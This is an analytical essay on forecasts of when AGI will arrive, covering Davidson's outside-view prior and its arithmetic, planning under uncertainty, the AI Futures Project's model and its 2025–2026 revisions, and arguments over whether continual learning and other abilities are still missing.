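In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) took what forecasters call the outside view, which judges a case by similar past cases. In his summary, *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, he imagines someone who went into isolation when AI research began in 1956. Once a year this person learns how many researchers and how much compute the field has, and that nobody has built AGI, which Davidson defines as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asks what probability this person should give to AGI by 2036.

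He starts from a rule of the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Treat each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. After n failures and no successes, Laplace's rule puts the chance of success in the next year at 1/(n + 2). For AGI this is absurd at the start, since it gives a 50% chance in the first year of research and 91% within ten. Davidson therefore replaces the 2 with 1/p, where p is the first-trial probability, the chance that a sensible person would have given to success in year one:

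chance of AGI next year = 1 ÷ (1/p + n)

Each failure makes a low annual chance look more likely, so the estimate falls as n grows. To get the chance over several years, multiply the chances of failing in each. The chance of failing next year is (1/p + n − 1) ÷ (1/p + n). The chance of failing again the year after is (1/p + n) ÷ (1/p + n + 1). Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, so after m years only the first numerator and the last denominator remain. Subtracting the result from 1 gives

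chance of AGI within m years = m ÷ (1/p + n + m − 1)

The forecast then depends almost entirely on p, which Davidson chose by comparing AGI with four kinds of development. He gave most weight to ambitious goals that a serious scientific field was trying to reach. Such fields have sometimes succeeded quickly. Physicists did not know about the strong nuclear force in 1930, but they had built an atom bomb by 1945. Davidson thought AGI deserved at least a 5% chance in its first 50 years, which requires p to be about 1/1000 or more. For an upper limit, he looked at technologies that transformed work and society. He counted only two, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions, and after allowing for faster technological progress in modern times he preferred a p of at most 1/100. He gave less weight to famous mathematical conjectures and to other exciting technologies now in development. His best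 guess for p was about 1/300.

By the end of 2020, the field had gone 64 years without achieving AGI, and 16 years remained until the end of 2036. The formula puts the probability of AGI by then at 16 ÷ (300 + 64 + 16 − 1) = 16/379, or about 4%.

Counting one trial per calendar year leaves out how fast the field was growing, so Davidson also counted trials in two other ways. A typical research field adds about 4% more researchers a year, so he counted each 4% of growth as one trial. AI was growing at about 11% a year, which makes 2.75 trials a year. If it had grown at that pace since 1956, the formula would give 44 ÷ (300 + 176 + 44 − 1), or 8.5%, close to his central estimate of 8%. For compute, he used evidence from image recognition that 1% more researchers helped about as much as 5% more compute, so he counted each 20% increase in the compute behind the largest system as one trial. By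 that measure, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 added about 23 trials, as many as a typical field gets in 23 years.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Growth in researchers | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Growth in compute | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| Davidson's overall chance of AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |

The central overall figure is roughly a weighted average of the three methods' results, with 30% weight on each and 10% on AGI being impossible, which gives 0.3 × (4 + 8 + 15) = 8.1%. He put the overall chance of AGI by 2100 at 20%, with a range from 5% to 35%.

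These figures date from 2021. At the end of 2026, after 70 failed years, the calendar rule gives a 10/379 chance of AGI in the 10 years to 2036, or 2.6%, with 0.9% for p = 1/1000 and 5.6% for p = 1/100. The chance of AGI by 2036 has fallen since 2020 almost entirely because the window is shorter, since the chance within the next ten years was 2.7% at the end of 2020 and is 2.6% now. The rule gives a 17% chance by 2100 and does not reach 50% for another 369 years.

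### Whether the rule still counts

That calculation leaves out everything AI systems learned to do between 2020 and 2026. Davidson never offered the result as his full opinion, and he listed the lack of such evidence as a main weakness. In 2021 he thought leaving it out made the near-term figures too high, because the best systems were so far from AGI. When he ruled out AGI before the end of 2028, his probability of AGI by 2036 roughly halved. In 2026 leaving it out makes the figures too low. Some of his inputs are also out of date. His central case capped spending on the largest system at $1 billion through 2036, but in January 2025 Amodei was already talking of tens of billions.

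The formula also treats AI research as a series of independent attempts with the same chance of success each time, which it is not. Davidson tested this by building a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order. After a few decades, the two models' estimates of the chance of AGI in the next year were within a factor of two of each other. This holds only if the forecaster has no idea how many steps remain. Forecasters in 2026 do have ideas about that, even if they disagree, so this defence of the formula is weaker than it was.

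Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the model with diagrams. When it appeared on the forum LessWrong, one reader called the prior "useless", arguing that there is no clear-cut first trial, so it makes no sense to give one a probability, p, that then determines the probabilities of all the later ones. Davidson can answer part of this, since a forecaster who switches from yearly to monthly trials can lower p to match, and the results barely change. But he has no comparable answer on p itself, which is a judgment, and the chance of AGI by 2036 varies about sixfold across his preferred range for it.

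Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum raised other points under *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*. One thought the prior put AGI too late. They argued that the number of people interested in AI timing grows as AGI approaches, so a randomly chosen one should expect AGI soon, perhaps after that number doubles once more. But the pioneers of a growing field could have reasoned the same way and been badly wrong. Another reader observed that the same prior should apply to mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and other similarly ambitious goals. Davidson had anticipated this problem and capped p to avoid predicting far more breakthroughs than have occurred.

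The prior can still serve as a starting point. A 2.6% chance by 2036 means odds of about 1 to 37, so raising it to 50% takes evidence about 37 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it does not. The researcher-growth version gives 5.3% from the end of 2026 and needs a factor of about 18. Factors of that size are plausible. Under the calendar rule, AGI is centuries away in most possible worlds, and in few of those would AI already be completing software tasks that take professionals hours. The same evidence is much worse at distinguishing AGI in 2035 from AGI in 2055. So the outside view is now a poor guide to the next decade, but a fair reason to keep some probability on the second half of the century. Davidson has since built models of the AI research process itself. Lifland and colleagues cite one in which superintelligence is about a year away if AI can speed up its own development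 through software alone.

### Planning with a wide curve

Telling a minister "we don't know" is dangerous because they may take it as permission to believe whichever date is convenient. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on because the experts also think it might not erupt. In the interview he says the mayor should prepare an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes within a year, and start on earthworks in case it takes ten. Waiting for the experts to agree is no better, since they probably won't until the event is very close, when only crude responses remain.

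Ord thinks preparing for early arrival deserves more effort than its probability alone suggests, because the world would be least prepared for it. He thinks governments and academics do far too little to hedge against early arrival, while people who already work on AI safety may do too much and risk simply betting on an early date.

He asks them to picture transformative AI arriving in 2035. The US presidency would have changed hands twice, different companies might lead, and export controls might have pushed China to build a strong chip industry. Plans that depend on today's politicians and companies would be much less useful. People who had staked their credibility on an early date might have lost it.

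A later date also leaves time for work that takes years to have an effect, such as founding a research field, training students or rising through a government department. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have an effect. He gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. If a slow project is worth nothing once AGI arrives, it has to be 1.25 times as good as the best quick alternative when the chance of AGI coming first is 20%, twice as good when the chance is 50%, and ten times as good when it is 90%.

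Some slow projects are still worth choosing even on Lifland and colleagues' forecast. They give a 35% to 65% chance of arrival before 2028. Because of that chance alone, a slow project would have to be 1.5 to 2.9 times as good as a quick one, and a five-year project would have to be better still. Ord guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to pay off should still choose it about half the time.

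The critic who gave fully automated AI research a 50% chance within five years accepted Ord's wide curve but rejected his advice. They argued that effort aimed at early arrival does more good per hour, because fewer people will have had time to work on the problem, the world will look more like the present one and so be easier to design for, and the danger is greater. They added that such work usually remains useful if AGI comes late, while work designed for a late date often fails if it comes early. A planner has to multiply this leverage, the good that effort does in a given scenario, by the scenario's probability. Someone who gives 20% to the next five years should still put them first if an hour's work does more than four times as much good there. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, questions whether the advantage is so clear.

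Another reader thought Ord gave existing hedging too much credit. Much research on problems other than alignment (giving AI the right goals) assumes there will be time to finish it, and the reader saw no good answer to early arrival except pausing AI development. Planning for early arrival can also do harm. One reader complained that Anthropic and other companies use the prospect of imminent AGI to justify pushing the technology forward. Another replied that these companies exist to build AGI and would do so with or without a good justification.

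Ord wants governments and the safety community to make sure that somebody is preparing for each plausible arrival date, while individuals specialise in what they are well placed to do. Mowshowitz sets a stricter test for any single plan, although he expects AGI much sooner than Ord does. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, or if it has no fallback should 2027 pass without superintelligence.

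## The case for AGI within a few years

People who expect AGI within a few years mostly argue from trends. AI has improved fairly steadily, and if those trends hold, it will match skilled professionals at long, complicated jobs by around 2030. AI should be able to do much of the work of AI research well before it can do every job, and progress would then speed up. People who accept this argument still disagree about how soon AI can take over AI research and how much that would speed up progress.

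### Why trends might be enough

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that AI is already intelligent enough for most office work, since it can answer quantum physics questions that most office workers couldn't. In his view it still falls short because it gets confused, takes little initiative, lacks awareness of its situation and makes things up. Based on time horizons and similar measures, he thinks AI is overcoming these weaknesses fast enough to reach human level near the early end of his range of dates.

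*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post that introduced the AI Futures Project's current model, uses a rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. By that rule, a seven-year-old trend is a fair guide to the next seven years but a poor guide to the next thirty. The case for short timelines requires the trend to hold only until AI research speeds up, so seven years would be enough.

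One objection to short timelines is that current systems may lack some ability that more compute and training won't supply. Kokotajlo dismisses most of the proposed candidates because he has seen AI overcome many supposed barriers over the past ten years. He does take seriously continual learning (gaining lasting knowledge and skill from experience after training, as people do on the job) and data efficiency (learning from few examples).

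Even so, he doubts that AI needs either ability to speed up AI research a great deal. Companies could instead train models on far more varied and much longer practice tasks, pool what all the deployed copies learn, and let models keep large files of notes. On this view, AI only has to become excellent at AI research, because faster research would then lead to the missing abilities sooner. The argument fails if AI research itself turns out to depend on one of those abilities.

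### Inside the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model quantifies this account by simulating research at a leading AI company. Its central quantity is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. Software efficiency measures how much less compute newer methods need to reach the same ability. If a company trains with three times as much compute, using new methods that need only a third as much for the same result, its effective compute rises ninefold. In most simulations, software contributes more than compute to progress towards AGI. This matters for the argument because researchers can improve software without waiting for new chip factories.

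The group connects effective compute with ability using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Each tenfold rise in training compute adds the same number of points. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the current score at 161, rising by 15 points a year.

The model then calculates how much coding gets done by combining the work of human programmers and AI agents. As effective compute grows, AI takes over a larger share of coding tasks along an S-shaped curve. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up coding. The Automated Coder arrives when AI agents, running on 5% of the company's compute, could do as much coding on their own as the human programmers could without AI.

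Faster coding does not speed up research by the same factor, because experiments also need compute, and a company that writes code 20 times faster has no more chips. It can still gain by choosing better experiments, so the model tracks research taste separately. Lifland estimates that an experiment chosen by a top researcher is worth about four times as much as one chosen by a median researcher. The Superhuman AI Researcher arrives when AI has the taste of the best human researcher as well as the coding ability. Some evidence suggests that AI's taste is improving quickly. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research-taste tasks that have checkable answers.

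The last part is a feedback loop in which better AI does more research, research raises software efficiency, and higher efficiency makes better AI. But ideas get harder to find as a field advances, which works against the loop. Whether the loop runs away depends on a ratio the group calls b, the time each doubling of AI's research uplift takes divided by the time the previous doubling took. The group calculates b for the period after AI has automated research, counting only gains in research taste.

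The model published with *AI 2027* had a b of about 0.7. If the first doubling took three months, ten doublings would take under ten months. With the b of 1.2 in the December 2025 model's median case, they would take about six and a half years. Growth in compute would shorten that, but the difference would still be large, and the group had little data to choose between the two values. In 38% of the December simulations, b was below 1, so each doubling took less time than the last.

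Each simulation draws its inputs at random from ranges the forecaster chose, and many simulations give a probability distribution. The forecasters then adjust it by judgment. In December 2025, Lifland's version of the model had a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. He moved it to mid-2032, mostly because the model might contain unnoticed mistakes and because companies might run short of good training data.

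METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses a simple model with deliberately conservative assumptions. Its median forecast is that AI will automate more than 99% of AI research and development by late 2032. In most of its simulations, AI software becomes at least 1,000 times more efficient by 2035. The conservative assumptions delay the forecast date by several years but still put very powerful AI within a decade, provided that compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates.

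### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

The model cannot produce a date until somebody decides how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. In the December 2025 version, the forecaster did this by choosing the time horizon an Automated Coder would have, and the model calculated when AI would reach it.

Nobody knows which horizon to use as the threshold. Kokotajlo wondered whether a one-month horizon at 80% success would be enough, or whether the horizon would have to be 100 years. The second is 1,200 times the first, or about ten doublings, so at one doubling every four months the choice moves the date by almost three and a half years. Horizons also depend on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that they are around 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks, and two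 or three times shorter on tasks picked at random from AI companies' own work. A forecaster who applies a threshold from one of these scales to another could be wrong by about two years.

In August 2026 the group added revenue and coding uplift as alternatives. For revenue, the group guesses how much the leading AI company would be earning when it first has an Automated Coder. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points, which at the present pace means tenfold a year. The group expects growth to slow soon and uses a median rate of five- to sevenfold a year. Revenue is easy to measure, but it depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company sets aside for customers.

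Coding uplift gets the most weight because its threshold is less of a guess and its growth is closer to a simple exponential. The main difficulty is measuring current uplift.

The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the same few people guessed the inputs for all three methods, and all three use the same projection of effective compute. The group admits that it may have been subconsciously biased towards inputs that confirmed its views, and Lifland had seen the results of a simplified uplift calculation before he set his own uplift inputs.

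### Working the uplift rule

That simplified calculation needs only three numbers. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the rule tracks uplift minus one, and assumes that this quantity doubles at regular intervals:

months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at Automated Coder − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20x at the Automated Coder. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive around May 2028.

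The threshold matters much less here than it does for time horizons. Using the full model's median of 32x instead of 20x adds less than four months. The other two inputs matter more, and the evidence for them is weaker. A survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026 gave an average coding uplift of 4x. METR had measured between 1.04x and 1.2x, but thought those figures were too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo's 2x is a compromise, informed by researcher Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7x for AI research work as a whole.

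The doubling time comes mostly from the same kind of survey. Anthropic staff reported 1.25x in September 2025 and 4x about seven months later, which implies a doubling every two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because the model behind the later figure was unusually strong for its date, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again to 5 months because researchers he trusts thought growth was slower. The two survey figures are also not directly comparable, because the earlier one is a median for 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean.

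The group defends self-reports by arguing that steady exaggeration would not affect the doubling time. If people always overstate uplift minus one threefold, the true starting point is about 1.6 doublings lower, but the slope is the same. This argument fails if exaggeration has grown, for instance because staff have become more enthusiastic or because they now use AI for tasks they would never have bothered to do themselves.

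The next table keeps the 20x threshold and varies the two weaker inputs.

| Uplift minus one doubles every | Uplift now: 1.2x | Uplift now: 2x | Uplift now: 4x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | July 2028 | November 2027 | May 2027 |
| 5 months | May 2029 | May 2028 | September 2027 |
| 7 months | June 2030 | February 2029 | March 2028 |

If all nine combinations were equally likely, the median would be May 2028. A third of the dates fall before the end of 2027. The earliest date is 12 months before the median and the latest is 25 months after it, so even this small grid of plausible guesses is skewed toward later dates, as most AGI forecasts are.

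The inputs are correlated, though. Someone who trusts the Anthropic surveys will accept both the 4x uplift and the 3.5-month doubling time, and so arrive at May 2027, while someone who distrusts them will probably choose a lower uplift and a longer doubling time, and arrive at 2030. This correlation puts more probability at both ends of the distribution without moving its middle.

### How the group's dates have moved

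Kokotajlo and Lifland revised their AGI forecasts for years before there was a forecasting model. According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median moved from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022, and Lifland's moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2038 at the start of 2024. When *AI 2027* came out, Alexander advised readers in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* to treat the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

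| Published | Automated Coder (median) | Later milestones |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland 2030, for a slightly stronger milestone | AGI: Kokotajlo 2028, Lifland 2031 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo 2030, Lifland mid-2032 | Superhuman AI Researcher: Kokotajlo 2031 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI: both about 1.5 years earlier than before |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Superhuman AI Researcher: Kokotajlo end of 2028, Lifland about 2030 |
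| November 2026 | Not the focus | Superhuman AI Researcher: 2027 for every author |

A prominent critic of the 2025 model writes under the name titotal. Much of the dispute was about a "superexponential" trend, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before. If every doubling takes 10% less time, infinitely many doublings fit into ten times the length of the first. With a first doubling of four months, the horizon becomes infinite in 40 months, and neither today's horizon nor the chosen threshold has much effect on the date. titotal thought the group had too little evidence for a curve that did so much to determine the date in advance.

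Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and agreed to change the write-up, but he and his colleagues still considered their forecast the best available and invited critics to produce a better one. They pointed out that their corrected models, with medians of 2029 and 2030, still gave a 25% to 40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. In July 2025 Lifland moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

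The group kept a superexponential trend in December because, it argued, an AI able to beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. Switching to a plain exponential still moved Kokotajlo's model date for the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034, with his other inputs unchanged. The uplift method introduced in August depends much less on the shape of the curve, so it answers much of titotal's objection.

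With Lifland's median inputs, the December model predicts a superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than the equivalent version of the *AI 2027* model, which predicted January 2027. About two of those years come from lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research early on. The older model left out diminishing returns to software research and had a bug that exaggerated the early speed-up. New estimates of the time-horizon trend, slower growth in compute and staff, and compute limits on experiments each added about a year.

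In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reversed part of this shift, because AI was getting better at coding faster than the group had expected. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he required of an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. At a steady four months per doubling, that cut alone brings the date forward by about six months.

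The August update changed the dates little but clarified an assumption behind them. Earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but some of the authors had assumed there would be none. Since the update, all the forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Brendan Halstead, who published his own forecast for the first time, thought the model was too confident. It gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, which he lowered to 60% and 80%.

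### The November 2026 update

Less than three months later, on 10 November, Lifland and colleagues published *Q3.5 Timelines Update: Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. All of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and they put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. They assumed in both forecasts that nobody would substantially and deliberately slow development, but they hope for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

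Their largest single reason for the revision was METR's report on Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI was making the company's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. In December 2025, the group had also cut its estimate of AI's early effect on research more than any other estimate. But METR's range was wide. If AI accounted for the same share of the acceleration, the low end of that range would imply a speed-up of only about 1.24 times, and the case for such a large revision would be much weaker.

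The group then estimated the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of labour uplift as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in software research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
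| Davidson's simple model, if software improvements alone can sustain the feedback loop | 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model simulations that match the 1.7x speed-up | February 2027 |

Several of these methods draw on the same company's data or on staff reports of uplift, so they are not six independent confirmations. The earliest date is also the most fragile, because Lifland and colleagues obtained it by discarding nearly all the model's simulations and keeping the few that had matched events. This procedure is correct if the model was right and something improbable happened, but if the model was wrong, the surviving simulations may match November's figure for the wrong reasons and predict 2027 poorly. They looked for the source of the error but reached no strong conclusion. The date moved later when they also required the simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026.

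Simpler evidence favours short timelines. In December 2025 Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that progress would slow within a year or two, because companies could not keep expanding reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as fast as they had since 2024. Benchmark progress sped up instead. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that events were already moving at about 75% of the scenario's pace, which would have put the Automated Coder in mid-2027 without any further acceleration.

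The group moved its dates earlier three times in one year, which could mean it was reacting too slowly to news, but three is a small number and the revisions of 2025 went the other way. Mowshowitz, who had already expected rapid progress, thought many forecasters were only now updating when they should have done so sooner. His own forecast for 2027 is more cautious than theirs, at a little under 50%. But if nobody slows development, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2028.

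### Others who expect AGI soon

The earliest official forecast came from Anthropic, which told the White House in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It defined this as AI with intellectual ability matching or exceeding that of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* calls Anthropic the only AI company with an official AGI timeline, but gives the forecast only about a 6% chance. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark repeated the forecast in September 2025, and it has only a few months left to come true. The company has made more cautious claims about its own research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, as writing that AI is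 speeding up the company's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much".

Paul Christiano's view carries weight because he helped develop the training method behind modern chatbots, now heads the AI safety nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures, a Toronto series on AI safety. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he saw no evidence that progress would slow within four years. Judging by the years since 2018, he said, the world could by then have billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything.

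His shorter forecast depends on AI speeding up its own development. He argued that AI produced more advances in mathematics during October 2026 than were made in the previous decade, and asked what would follow if the same happened in machine learning. Machine learning is messier than mathematics and needs more compute, but companies are putting far more money and attention into automating it. The analogy is weakest on compute, because a mathematician can often check a proof without running anything, whereas a new training method usually has to be tested in experiments. The AI Futures Model treats the compute for those experiments as a main limit on progress.

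In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Christiano gave a 1 in 3 chance that, without any slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year, according to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026). That milestone is much harder than a Superhuman AI Researcher. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* quotes him describing AI systems "much better than humans at almost everything". His estimate is compatible with his four-year extrapolation, since it leaves a 2 in 3 chance that no such AI exists within the year.

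Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a similar but qualified warning. She said that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but according to Mother Jones she also called for much more, and better, concrete evidence. The magazine describes the people raising these alarms as a small world, so the judgments of the several who changed their minds in the same month were not independent. Most of them were responding to a single report, and Anthropic had withheld much of the report's evidence from the public. Even they mostly think the extreme dangers are more likely a few years away than a few months.

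Ege Erdil, whose later dates Ord contrasted with Amodei's, debated Kokotajlo in late November. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Kokotajlo gave a more than 50% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil gave about 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on the online shop Steam, and robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed.

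## The case that a few abilities are still missing

Kokotajlo thinks AI can take over AI research without learning on the job as people do, and that faster research would then supply whatever is missing. Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and AI researchers Andrej Karpathy and Ilya Sutskever have doubted this. They expect today's language models to be part of AGI, unlike Yann LeCun, who wants a different kind of system. But each has named abilities that more compute and more training of the same kind would not supply.

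Most researchers surveyed in early 2025 shared that doubt. In a survey of 475 researchers published that March by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. They answered before AI won gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad and before coding agents became reliable. The question also didn't cover timing, so someone who expects one more advance by 2028 and someone who expects fifty more years of work could both answer "unlikely".

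### Learning on the job

In a June 2025 essay on his podcast's website, Dwarkesh Patel called language models' lack of continual learning "a huge huge problem". He had spent over a hundred hours building language-model tools to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays, and he rated the results five out of ten. His human editors got better by noticing small things and working out what the audience liked. A model also picked up his taste after he had rewritten a few of its paragraphs, but it lost this when the session ended.

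An obvious remedy is for the model to write notes for its next session. Patel compares this to a saxophone class in which each student tries the instrument for the first time, writes down advice for the next student and leaves. However good the notes become, nobody will play well on a first attempt. He used the example again in August 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, to explain why he doubts that AI can do whole jobs from notes alone.

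Developers could teach more skills in advance, but many skills are too specific to one workplace. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) describes a dinner with a biologist whose work included judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher there said a company could easily train a model to do this. Patel agreed, but the biologist's lab prepares its slides in its own way, and its next small task would need another training run. He thinks most jobs involve a hundred such judgments a day.

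His doubts about scale come from how slowly models learn. He estimates that in training they are about a million times less data-efficient than people. Developers compensate by giving a thousand copies of a model the same coding problem, each in an identical copy of the software, and reinforcing whatever worked. In the June 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he points out that this works only for tasks that a computer can both replay and check. Nobody can fight the same election or build the same business a thousand times, and the result of a single attempt may take years to appear. To master such work, an AI would have to learn from very little experience.

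Models do learn quickly from their context window, the text they can take into account at once, but this takes a great deal of memory. Patel calculated that each token (a word or part of a word) adds about 320 kilobytes to the working memory of Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta. A session of a million tokens, about what an hour of video uses, would therefore need some 320 gigabytes. By comparison, training stores less than a tenth of a bit per token in the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned.

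Patel thinks the problem could be solved. One promising method is on-policy self-distillation. After a long session, developers train the original model to make the same predictions as the copy that has the whole session in its context. This moves the lessons into the weights without anyone writing a test. He also describes "dreaming", a more speculative method in which the AI builds simulations of its work and practises in them.

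Ryan Greenblatt replied to the 2025 essay that AI differs from people here only in degree. People probably learn at work by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting. AI does the same through reinforcement learning, but it was worse at judging its own success and learned less from each attempt, though both were improving. He also compared a human lifetime of thinking, at perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations, with coming training runs of about 10²⁷, more than 3,000 times as many. A system that learned as efficiently as a person and had that much compute would be vastly superhuman almost immediately. AGI therefore probably doesn't require full human efficiency, and Greenblatt expected AI to automate AI research before it learned that efficiently.

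### Planning, consistency and generalisation

Hassabis has a longer list, and it has changed. In early 2025 he named reasoning, long-term memory and hierarchical planning (planning at several levels, from broad goals down to single actions). At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he named continual learning, long-term planning and consistency, according to Digital Watch's *DeepMind chief outlines limits of current AGI systems*. By then he accepted that advanced models could handle short reasoning tasks.

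A larger training run would not close the first of these gaps, because even a bigger model's knowledge is fixed before release. Planning may need a new design. According to The Decoder, Hassabis has said that researchers have made good progress on world models, which predict how a situation will change, but have yet to find the best way to combine them with planning algorithms. He also complains that models are inconsistent, still failing at simple tasks while doing very well at hard ones. It is less clear why scale would not fix this, since models make fewer mistakes with each generation.

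Hassabis is nonetheless confident in present methods. The newsletter The AI Corner quotes him saying that he cannot imagine them turning out to be a dead end, though there might be "one or 2 things missing on top". At Davos in January 2026, he had also spoken of one or two breakthroughs, according to the interview summary *Demis Hassabis* (2026).

Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel about continual learning, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, but he traces the problem to something more basic. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, from November 2025, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", needing far more examples to learn something and transferring it less well to new situations. He expected another hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference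 but not to transform everything. Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever* reports that he concluded the field is now short of ideas rather than compute. One idea he wants to develop is the value function, which estimates whether an attempt is going well before the final result is known.

Karpathy, who used to lead AI at Tesla, mainly criticised AI agents when he spoke to Patel in October 2025. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noticed that Karpathy set a high standard for the word "agent", using it to mean something like an employee or intern you would hire. By that standard, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, agents fell short in intelligence and context. Karpathy also said they lacked continual learning and stumbled on work unlike their training data. He called the problems tractable but difficult, and predicted a "decade of agents" rather than the year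 of agents that others had announced.

### Would scale have been enough anyway?

Patel states the main objection to his own view well. Most of the problems that natural language processing researchers once thought were fundamental were solved when companies trained on enough text with enough compute. Poor data efficiency in training matters little if a company pays for training once and then serves billions of sessions. And if a context window could hold the first six months of a job, the model would never need to update its weights. Similarly, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Amodei thinks human-style learning on the job probably does not matter, because learning within the context window falls between people's short-term and long-term learning.

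Reasoning is the objection's strongest example. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), described how models trained on mathematics and code puzzles with checkable answers began breaking problems into steps without anyone telling them how. But they did so because of a new stage of training, and OpenAI released o1, its first model of this kind, about a year and a half after GPT-4. Some people call that scaling, since developers applied more training to the same sort of model, while others call it a breakthrough. Two people who disagree about whether "scaling is enough" may therefore expect the same future, and the AAAI question about "current AI approaches" does not distinguish between them.

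Critics also accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts. Patel admitted in December 2025 that he had done this and defended it. In 2020 he would have been certain that a model as good as Gemini 3 could automate half of knowledge work. Models had since gained general understanding, reasoning and the ability to learn from a few examples, yet AI companies' revenue was about one ten-thousandth of what he thought real AGI would earn. He concluded that AGI required more than he had thought, and he expected to find further requirements by 2030, after real progress on continual learning.

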